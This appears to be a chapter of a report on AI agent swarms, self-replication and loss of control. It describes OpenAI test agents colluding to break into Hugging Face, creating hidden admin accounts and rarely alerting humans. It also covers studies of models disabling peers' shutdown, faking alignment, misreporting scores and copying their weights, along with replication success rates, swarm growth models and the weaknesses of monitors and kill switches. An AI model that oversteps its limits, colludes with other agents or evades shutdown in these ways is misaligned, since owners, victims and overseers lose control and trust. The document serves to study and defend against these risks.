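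On 10 July an agent obtained working logins for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. The next morning it extracted private data from the company's servers, and agents working on other projects quickly switched to the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and gained administrator access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code there.

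Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so this was probably luck. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

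OpenAI found out what its agents had done only because other agents had started attacking its own network. An alarm on 19 July led staff to investigate, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. They stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down. Six days later, they found another version still running and shut it down too.

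OpenAI therefore regained control, but its response came on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting in May. For most of that time it could have switched the agents off but didn't know it needed to. Even after it knew, it had trouble finding every running version of its model, which is the bookseller's problem on a much larger scale.

### Who was in charge of the agents

OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they had not created one another, but they still developed chains of command. One agent with a large budget for its task took over the notes of an earlier agent working on the same problem. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

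The agents also ordered each other to wait or stop, with mixed success. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to consent or object. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. In a different case, an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. Another complained that a team had ignored its requests to pause.

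Because any agent could post under any name, the agents had trouble knowing whose orders to follow. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. After that, at least 19 agents began adding digital signatures to their messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

An OpenAI employee who posted a stop order on this board would have looked like just another agent. Some agents might well have obeyed, since they often held off when another agent asked, but they would have had no particular reason to give a human's message more weight. OpenAI had authority over the agents because it controlled the machines, but it had no recognised position within the group.

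Messages from other agents could also persuade a reluctant agent to act. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it to. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A different agent noted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

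Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, while others saw no way to do it. Developers could easily give agents a way to report what other agents are doing, but that wouldn't help if the agents chose not to use it.

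Some of these findings are uncertain because the investigators also relied on agents. The three of them could not read all the material in six days, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large nested groups of helpers. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

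We can learn little from the incident about whether a group would defy its owner, because nobody at OpenAI ordered the agents to stop while they were attacking Hugging Face. They did break the rules of their task, which required them to use one particular weakness in the software. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks also cooperated without any person asking them to, which is new. Together they did things that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a single long-running agent could have done. Some ran experiments that ruined their own chances of passing the test and could only benefit the others.

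### A step towards takeover, or careless security

Cotra, who gave her personal view after the investigation, thinks the incident was far more serious than any earlier recorded case. Six months before, the known cases mostly involved single agents editing a test or looking up an answer. Compared with those, she wrote, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects agents to be capable of running a hidden group inside an AI company within about six months. Such a group might recruit each newer model and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed more of its work to AI. By the time the group controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems. She also fears that future groups will hide better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

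Some evidence supports the early part of this story. New agents joined the group readily, almost none thought of alerting people, and OpenAI overlooked the board for weeks. But the agents on the board were trying to deceive an automated scorer and rarely thought about hiding from people, so their success doesn't show that they could survive a determined search. Once OpenAI began searching, it found them and locked away the model's weights. The later steps also require the company to keep expanding its use of AI without noticing anything wrong, for much longer than the weeks it overlooked the board. "Halfway" is only an impression.

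Critics put more of the blame on OpenAI. The security company Recorded Future titled its piece *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Readers of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but wrote that real trust in its people would be better.

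OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. It had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Staff could have stopped the agents on 27 June but decided not to. After the most serious alarms, OpenAI's staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

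Better security would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would not have removed the agents' tendency to organise themselves. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Cotra is right that the tendency is alarming, though as the critics say, it did so much damage because ordinary precautions were missing. The critics' point is more useful for now to anyone responsible for a group of agents, because a company can already separate its machines but can't yet reliably train its agents not to collude.

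### Whether many separate systems are safer than one

OpenAI could end the incident because it owned all the agents. In a multipolar world, where there are many AI systems or owners and none dominates, no single company would be in that position. Some people expect such a world to be safer anyway, because rivals could watch each other and, if one system failed, the others would keep working.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for this. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out before the agents' owner knew about it. According to Zenity's *Refused at the Worst Moment*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters misclassified the defenders as attackers and blocked the requests. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which it could run on its own machines. If every available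 model had come from one supplier with one set of filters, Hugging Face might have been unable to use AI to investigate.

This protection depends on the systems failing in different ways. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss the same 10%, and the second and third add nothing. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure is hard to notice because it looks like agreement, with several agents checking the work and all approving it. Similar training data and methods could also give models from different companies some of the same weaknesses.

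Rivals also make poor monitors if they protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested this with eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in almost every trial. All eight sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked, by introducing deliberate errors into their answers, interfering with shutdown, pretending to be aligned or copying the other model's weights. Fortune describes models that inflated another model's scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

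A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models sometimes resist the shutdown of a peer, especially one they have worked well with. But the models it tested protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an agent that might be shut down. This suggests that they were acting out of loyalty to a colleague rather than siding with AI systems against people. This loyalty is still a problem for oversight, because a model that is loyal to an agent can't be relied on to monitor it. Developers could reduce the risk by choosing monitors that have not worked with the agents they check.

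*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides group failures into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible aims get in each other's way, as when one team on the message board ignored another's requests to pause. Conflict occurs when agents with different aims harm each other or bystanders. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people need them to compete or check each other. Adding rival systems may make it harder for one to dominate, but it also creates more opportunities for conflict and miscoordination.

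*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells several stories in which humanity dies out, though no system has to disobey and no single person or machine is the cause. In some of them, automated companies trade with each other in a "production web" that gradually stops needing people. The underlying process in these stories is competitive pressure to produce. Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it would continue even if different agents took over its parts, as a war or an economy would.

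Suppose two freight companies each earn £10 million a year while people approve their agents' decisions. If one drops the approvals, it becomes faster and earns £12 million, while its rival's earnings fall to £5 million. If both drop them, prices fall and each earns £7 million. Each company earns more by dropping the approvals, whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up poorer, with less control over their agents. Neither can afford to bring the approvals back alone, because its earnings would fall to £5 million.

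One objection to Critch is that a company whose AI really served its owners would not use its resources against their interests. This is a strong reply to the claim that the machines would wipe out their own shareholders, but it is less convincing about the loss of control, because in the freight example both companies' agents obey every order and serve their owners as well as the market allows. But competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and said that its research suffered significantly as a result.

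Whether a multipolar world is safer therefore depends on what goes wrong. If one developer's agents misbehave, as they did in July, other companies can help by detecting the attack and supplying tools to investigate it. If the trouble comes from how the systems interact, an owner may stop its own agents and still not stop the process. The freight companies could restore the approvals if both agreed to or a government required them to. Doing the same for agents spread across many countries would require an agreement between their governments.

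## Self-copying and the population size at which growth sustains itself

OpenAI could end the July attack on Hugging Face because it controlled the computers its agents ran on. An owner can usually stop any helpers an agent starts in the same way, but could not do this if the agent copied itself onto other people's computers. Switching off the original would not affect the copies, and if each copy could make more, people would have to disable every one. If a clean-up removed 990 of 1,000 copies and the other 10 then doubled in number every day, there would be more than 1,000 again within a week.

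### What a copy needs

METR described the danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. The UK's AI Security Institute divided the necessary skills into separate tests, called RepliBench. To replicate, an agent has to obtain the model's weights. It also needs computing power, which it could rent with earned or stolen money, or take by breaking into somebody's machines. It then has to start the model there and keep it running while people look for it.

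The difficulty of each step depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but an agent running on a closed model would have to steal weights that the developer guards. The largest models also need a greater number of specialised chips than most computers contain.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of these tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. On the Institute's own measure, the leading models' ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But none of RepliBench's tasks required a model to do everything in one go, which is much harder. An agent that managed each of four steps 80% of the time would complete all four only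 41% of the time.

METR seems to have thought that authorities would find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of rogue agents. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary, METR still made a specific threshold for this threat a low priority and focused on testing general autonomy and adaptability. That choice makes sense if replication depends mostly on those broader abilities.

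### Palisade's copying experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence. They told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request. The table gives the results for the first server.

| Model running the agent | Model copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
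|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 gained control about as often, so its advantage was in copying. The rates that Air and colleagues emphasise leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but refusals would slow a real outbreak, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

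Some copies went on to make further copies. In tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers launched the next attack from a machine that an agent had set up. The success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three hops after a single prompt, from Canada to the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

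The conditions were very favourable to the agents. Air and colleagues built each server with one simple weakness and no defences, left its passwords where real companies rarely keep them, and told the agents its address. The servers also had chips able to run the model. Every agent was instructed to copy, and the closed models copied an open model's weights, not their own. The experiment doesn't show that Claude or GPT-5.4 could steal its own weights, or that either would try.

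A line of copies sustains itself only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6%, that would take about 17 attempts per copy. Each successful copy in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy working at that pace could make 17 attempts in less than a day. Companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant, which Air and colleagues cite. Even a 6% success rate would therefore be enough on servers as easy as those in the experiment. The number of such servers matters more, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

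### Copying without an order to copy

Agents might also copy themselves as a means to some other goal. The Shanghai AI Laboratory report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers told each agent that it was running a service for outside users and had to keep it available, while an automated process kept shutting down its instances. The instructions did not mention copying.

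Eighteen of the 21 models started at least one new instance of themselves in some of their runs. Most only added instances to the group that the process was already shrinking. Seven sometimes solved the problem by setting up a separate group that the process would not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, in 70% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 20% of its runs, but exceeded three instances in 80%.

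These agents had permission to use the machines, and starting more instances is a normal way to keep a service running, so the result is weak evidence of a tendency to escape. It does show that an order to keep something going can lead an agent to copy itself, sometimes far more times than the job needs.

A 2024 experiment described by Air and colleagues provides stronger evidence that a model might copy itself against its developer's wishes. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. However, the AI Security Institute reports no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. For now, an outbreak seems more likely to start with a person deliberately releasing a self-copying agent. The Qwen models are free to download,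 and renting a machine that can run the smaller one costs $1 to $2 an hour.

### Why copies of large models do not evolve

Biological populations evolve as well as grow. If AI systems did the same, a defence that worked against one generation might fail against the next. Hintze tested several ways this might happen in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026).

Copying a model's weights file is easy and exact. Because every copy is identical, natural selection has no differences to act on, so the population cannot evolve. Hintze therefore tried copying with small random changes to the weights, using tiny models that had to perform a simple task. Their accuracy rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, on average, and then stalled. Most changes damaged the model's ability to copy itself. At the highest rate of change, most of the 100 populations died out, and 12 others survived by ceasing to change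 at all.

A model could instead write text and train a new model on it. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in general use. After about two days of computing on a powerful rented chip, the new model beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as the original did. Training 100 such models on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze expects each generation to lose more of the original's knowledge, and concludes that large models cannot feasibly replicate this way for now.

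This makes runaway evolution unlikely in the near future, but an outbreak wouldn't need evolution. Exact copying takes fewer resources, and it is the method that worked in Palisade's experiment. It also gives defenders a small advantage, since a method that detects one copy should detect others like it. That advantage may not last, because copies with identical weights can still change their behaviour by sharing what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Hintze did not test the case in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy a little further.

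### Growth when agents work alone

A population of AI agents that can copy themselves may still shrink. Copies disappear when defenders find them, a stolen password expires or the money for computing runs out. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a model from ecology to work out when new copies would outnumber these losses.

They count any running AI system that can help add others as a member of the population, but not a set of weights stored on a disk. An agent and the helpers it directs count as one member if they act as one system, so the bookseller's 156 agents might be a population of one. A population could grow by recruiting agents that are already running, as well as by making copies.

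The simplest case is a population of $N$ agents that work independently. In each round, every agent makes one attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and a success adds $\kappa$ agents on average. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members. The expected change in one round is

$$\text{gains} - \text{losses} = \kappa q N - \mu N = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

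The population therefore grows only if $\kappa q$ is greater than $\mu$, whatever its size. For example, let $\kappa$ be 0.5, so that two successes yield one new agent on average, and let $\mu$ be 0.1. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 100 agents gain 5 members and lose 10, while 10,000 agents gain 500 and lose 1,000, so both populations shrink by 5%.

With these figures, the population starts to grow once each agent's success rate passes 20%. This is a threshold in capability, because an increase from 19% to 21% turns a slow decline into exponential growth. The threshold also depends on how fast defenders remove agents. If they removed them twice as fast, the threshold would be 40%.

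### Growth when agents cooperate

Some animals do better in larger groups. In 1932 Warder Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in poisoned water in a group than alone. When this benefit is strong enough, a species has a critical population size, below which it declines and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

Crawley and Tanaka suggest that cooperating agents could have a critical size too. In their model, all $N$ agents work on one joint attempt in each round, and it succeeds with probability $p(N)$. Success gives every member the chance to add others, so the population gains $\kappa N$. The expected change is now

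$$N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

Group size matters in this case, because a larger group is more likely to succeed. The population neither grows nor shrinks when $p(N)$ equals $\mu/\kappa$, which Crawley and Tanaka call $p_{\text{crit}}$.

To find the critical size, they need to know how quickly success rises with numbers. They treat each attempt as a search through a branching set of possible actions. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by the number of options at each step, so doubling the number of agents lets the group look only a fixed distance further. They assume that each increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. It follows that every doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion:

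$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the size of a group that somebody has tested and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that group's success rate. The collaboration gain, $\beta$, measures how much extra agents help. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $p_{\text{crit}}$ and solving for $N$ gives the critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}} \times \bigl[(1 - p_{\text{ref}})/(1 - p_{\text{crit}})\bigr]^{1/\beta}$$

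In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. They would need to succeed 20% of the time to break even, so the group shrinks and looks safe. The collaboration gain is 0.035, which means that doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, from 90% to 87.8%. But a few more doublings are enough to bring it down to 80%:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = 16 \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463$$

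A group of more than 463 agents would be expected to grow, even though each agent is only as capable as the 16 in the test. The next table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| The 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Better defence raises the break-even rate from 20% to 30% | about 21,000 |

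If better defence removes agents one and a half times as fast, the critical size rises about 45-fold. Improvements in the agents can undo that benefit just as sharply, because the formula raises a ratio to the power of $1/\beta$, which is about 29 here. Small changes or errors in the ratio therefore have a large effect on the answer. If the laboratory knew only that the break-even rate lay between 18% and 22%, the critical size could be anything from about 230 to 950.

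Growth just above the critical size would also be slow. With $\kappa$ at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 0.1, a group of 1,000 agents would grow by about 1% in a round and take about 47 rounds to double. That would be two days if a round lasted an hour, but most of a year if it lasted a week. Defenders' chances of catching the group while it was still small would depend heavily on the length of a round.

### The effect of chance

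These equations describe averages, and a small population can die out through bad luck even when its average gains exceed its losses. Probability theory has a standard result for the simplest version, known as a birth–death process, in which agents act independently and the population gains or loses one at a time. Let gains be $R$ times as common as losses, and let $x$ be the chance that the line descending from one founder eventually dies out. The first event is a loss with probability $1/(1+R)$, which ends the line. Otherwise it is a gain, which leaves two agents whose lines must both die out:

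$$x = \frac{1}{1+R} + \frac{R}{1+R}\,x^2$$

The solutions are 1 and $1/R$. If $R$ is at most 1, extinction is certain. If $R$ is greater than 1, the chance of extinction is $1/R$ for one founder and $(1/R)^n$ for $n$ founders.

When gains exceed losses by 25%, for example, a single escaped agent's line dies out 80% of the time. With 10 agents at the start, the chance that all their lines die out falls to 11%, and with 20 it is about 1%. A company that had seen three or four escaped agents disappear on their own could easily conclude that escapes were harmless, even though the next one might spread.

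Chance affects a cooperating group differently, because all its members succeed or fail together. With the same values of $\kappa$ and $\mu$, a success turns 100 agents into 140 and a failure leaves 90. At the break-even rate of 20%, a typical run of five rounds contains one success and four failures, which leaves about 92. The average over many groups stays at 100 only because a few lucky ones grow very large. A typical group would need about 1,900 agents to hold its size, roughly four times the 463 the formula gives. The group could reduce the effect of chance by splitting into teams that made separate attempts, but each smaller team would succeed less often.

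### Testing the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim to predict how real agents would behave. One of its assumptions is that the agents never run short of machines to take over, so a population above the critical size grows forever in the model, which no real population could do.

A limit on resources can remove the threshold. Suppose gains fall in proportion to the share of suitable machines the agents have already taken, and the other figures from the example stay the same. With 20,000 suitable machines, a group would grow only if it had between about 570 and 4,800 agents, and it would then settle at around 4,800. With 10,000, no group would grow. In this example, securing half of the 20,000 machines would do more than any improvement in finding the agents after they had spread, because it would prevent outbreaks of any size.

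The model also assumes that each agent's risk of removal stays the same as the population grows. A larger group would be easier to notice because it would send more messages and use more electricity. Its members might also depend on a single account or service, so one discovery could remove many at once. In July a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same moment, which doesn't fit a constant rate of loss. But a very large group might overwhelm the people trying to remove it, which would lower each agent's risk.

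Nobody has measured the collaboration gain for the task of adding new agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results OpenAI had published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software faults, the fitted values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With those values, the critical size in the worked example would be between about 90 and 1,800. On a test of difficult web searches, the values ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, and the critical size would be between 23 and 45. Each fit uses three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger groups.

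Some evidence suggests that cooperation keeps helping in much larger groups. Zhan and colleagues, whose 2026 study Crawley and Tanaka cite, found that success on software tasks kept rising with up to 1,024 agents. Other work has found that coordination effort can cancel out the benefit of more agents. Crawley and Tanaka model this in several ways. If each extra agent contributes less useful work than the last, the critical size in their example rises from 463 to 1,714. If agents in large groups hinder one another, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. If a bottleneck limits the work a group can do, and the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, no group can grow.

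So the figure of 463 isn't evidence about real agents, and a real population might not have a critical size at all. The model's implication for testing is more robust, because it depends only on larger groups being better at adding members. If they are, testing a small group can't establish that a large one is safe. Companies already run much larger groups than those they publish results for. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16.

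A critical size would give some protection against a lone escaped agent, which would start far below it, but none if a company started thousands of agents and then lost control of them together. Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase the size of their groups gradually, measure in a controlled setting how success rises with numbers, and stay below the estimated critical size. Developers would have to repeat the measurements for every new model. This seems sensible, but the formula magnifies small errors so much that a developer would need to stay very far below its estimate.

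### Amodei's forecast and its critics

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of growth on a far larger scale. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei did not predict that a swarm would do this, but he thought that doing so might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

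Many security experts were doubtful. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few details of how such a takeover would happen. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Amodei also seemed to be extrapolating from the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards.

The most important objection is that AI swarms need chips. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its software is simple, whereas every agent in an AI swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that companies can monitor and cut off agents that use commercial models, while agents using open models still need someone to pay for computing. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer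 scientist at Cornell, told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that advanced chips are in limited supply and that agents would need human help to get many more.

In terms of Crawley and Tanaka's model, scarce chips mean that each success adds few agents, and the supply soon runs out. The Hugging Face attack doesn't count against this objection, because those agents ran at OpenAI's expense and never had to find their own computing power. Palisade's agents did set up working copies on new machines, but the researchers had provided the chips.

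However, the shortage of chips limits the number of agents more than the number of computers they could control. A few hundred agents might direct a very large botnet of ordinary devices that don't need to run a model themselves. If Amodei had something like this in mind, the shortage is a weaker objection than it first appears, although the agents would still depend on a limited number of machines that people could look for.

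Critics also argue that the internet is too varied for any one attacker to take over. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that its equipment comes from many manufacturers and runs different operating systems, with "no central switch to flip". This variety is a strong defence against a traditional worm, a self-spreading program that relies on one or two known faults. It may be weaker against agents that can look for a new fault in each machine. Qwen3.6-27B exploited a different weakness at each of its three hops, though all three were easy to exploit. Variety would still slow such agents, because a discovery about one system would not help them with most others.

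Some systems are also much less varied than the internet as a whole. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. Moshe Vardi of Rice University doubts that AI will take over the whole internet, but he told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and he fears a large industrial accident.

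Amodei's prediction about the entire internet goes well beyond the public evidence. By late 2026 no public test had shown agents finding suitable machines on the open internet, taking them over despite ordinary defences, and replacing their losses for weeks. His timing is harder to dismiss, because Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs nine months after the release of Opus 4, which succeeded in 6%. A smaller swarm that lasted for months and did serious damage seems considerably more plausible, because it would need only enough poorly defended machines to replace the agents it lost.

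## Whether control over an escaped system could be regained

A swarm of agents that kept replacing its losses for months would be a serious loss of control, but a reversible one if people could eventually get rid of it. Whether they could depends on who is trying, how much disruption they would accept and how much time they have. A government can close a data centre in its own country, which a foreign company can't do. The government might accept a week without the internet to stop an attack on hospitals, but probably not to stop a flood of spam. A ten-year clean-up would be too slow if the system could bring down the power grid next month.

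### Four grades of irreversibility

The 2026 International AI Safety Report redefines loss of control to cover cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*). The earlier phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", left unclear whether cases with an extremely costly recovery counted. Gruetzemacher treats the costly and impossible cases separately because people can plan a response to the first but can only try to prevent the second. "Impossible" is still ambiguous, because the system itself could undo some losses of control that people could not.

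| Grade | Example | Who could undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible at will | Summer Yue could not stop her email agent remotely | Yue, within minutes, by going to the computer it ran on |
| Reversible at high cost | Copies of an agent spread through a country's phone network | The government and phone companies, by closing the network for weeks and replacing equipment |
| Reversible only with the system's consent | An agent holds the only copy of a secret key, and a fleet of satellites obeys only commands signed with it | The agent, by giving up the key |
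| Physically irreversible | Human extinction | Nobody |

In the third example, the satellites' owner could switch off every computer the agent runs on and still be unable to steer any of the satellites. The agent might hand over the key if asked, but people who need its agreement are not in control. The owner could also abandon the fleet and launch another, which would make this a costly recovery. The grade therefore depends partly on what people are prepared to give up.

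Extinction is the clearest case of the fourth grade, since nobody would be left to give an order. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that causing it would not be easy for an AI. Gruetzemacher adds that a permanent loss of control could instead leave people alive but with no say in their future.

Regaining control of a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, count an operator's inability to "revert" unwanted outcomes as part of loss of control. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, where stopping the agent may not stop the payment.

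### What an owner can switch off

The least disruptive remedy is to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions, which loses only the work the agent was doing. Software companies now sell tools for this. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch can halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. CrowdStrike, a security company, offers a similar tool that also prevents a stopped agent from restarting. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga objects in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Cancelling access also fails if the agent has credentials nobody knows about, such as the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in July.

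An owner can also stop the model itself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, a system for doing this that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Before the software that runs a model produces any output, it has to check with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system has marked the job as stopped, output ends within 35 seconds. Output also stops if Control Room breaks down, so an agent would gain nothing by crashing it. OpenAI has installed Control Room across its research systems.

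People usually take much longer than thirty-five seconds to decide to shut a system down. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September kept running for more than two hours after monitoring software had flagged it. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless the monitoring software could trigger it without waiting for a person. OpenAI told Axios that it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

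An automatic switch would depend heavily on how good its monitor is. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A more sensitive monitor would catch more attacks but also stop more harmless work.

Control Room works only on software that requests its permission, which a copy outside OpenAI would never do. Shutting down all of OpenAI's servers wouldn't stop that copy either, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that it would cut off customers, whose critical services may depend on the model.

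### Cutting off networks and chips

To deal with copies on other people's machines, somebody has to cut the copies' connections or take away their computing power. Gulf News reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended in August that emergency controls be able to break the links between agents and the machines running their models. A company that did this internally might lose a day's work. Cutting off a whole region would also stop its card payments and deliveries, and Gruetzemacher warns that a disruption lasting days could cause enormous supply-chain shocks. Cutting networks keeps copies from spreading or coordinating, but a copy with its own chips can keep running.

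A model needs chips to run, so authorities can stop every copy in a data centre by closing it or cutting off its electricity, though this also stops all the other customers' work. But they have to know where the copies are and have control over the building. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence. Axios says that today's versions of this technology would have to be made harder to get round, and that countries would have to agree to build it into all cutting-edge chips. Even then, it would not affect chips already in use without it.

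### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what to do if all of this fails and an AI that has spread around the world poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which causes high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. This might stop the AI by wrecking its computers or their power lines. But each pulse would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land that strongly would take about 150 detonations.

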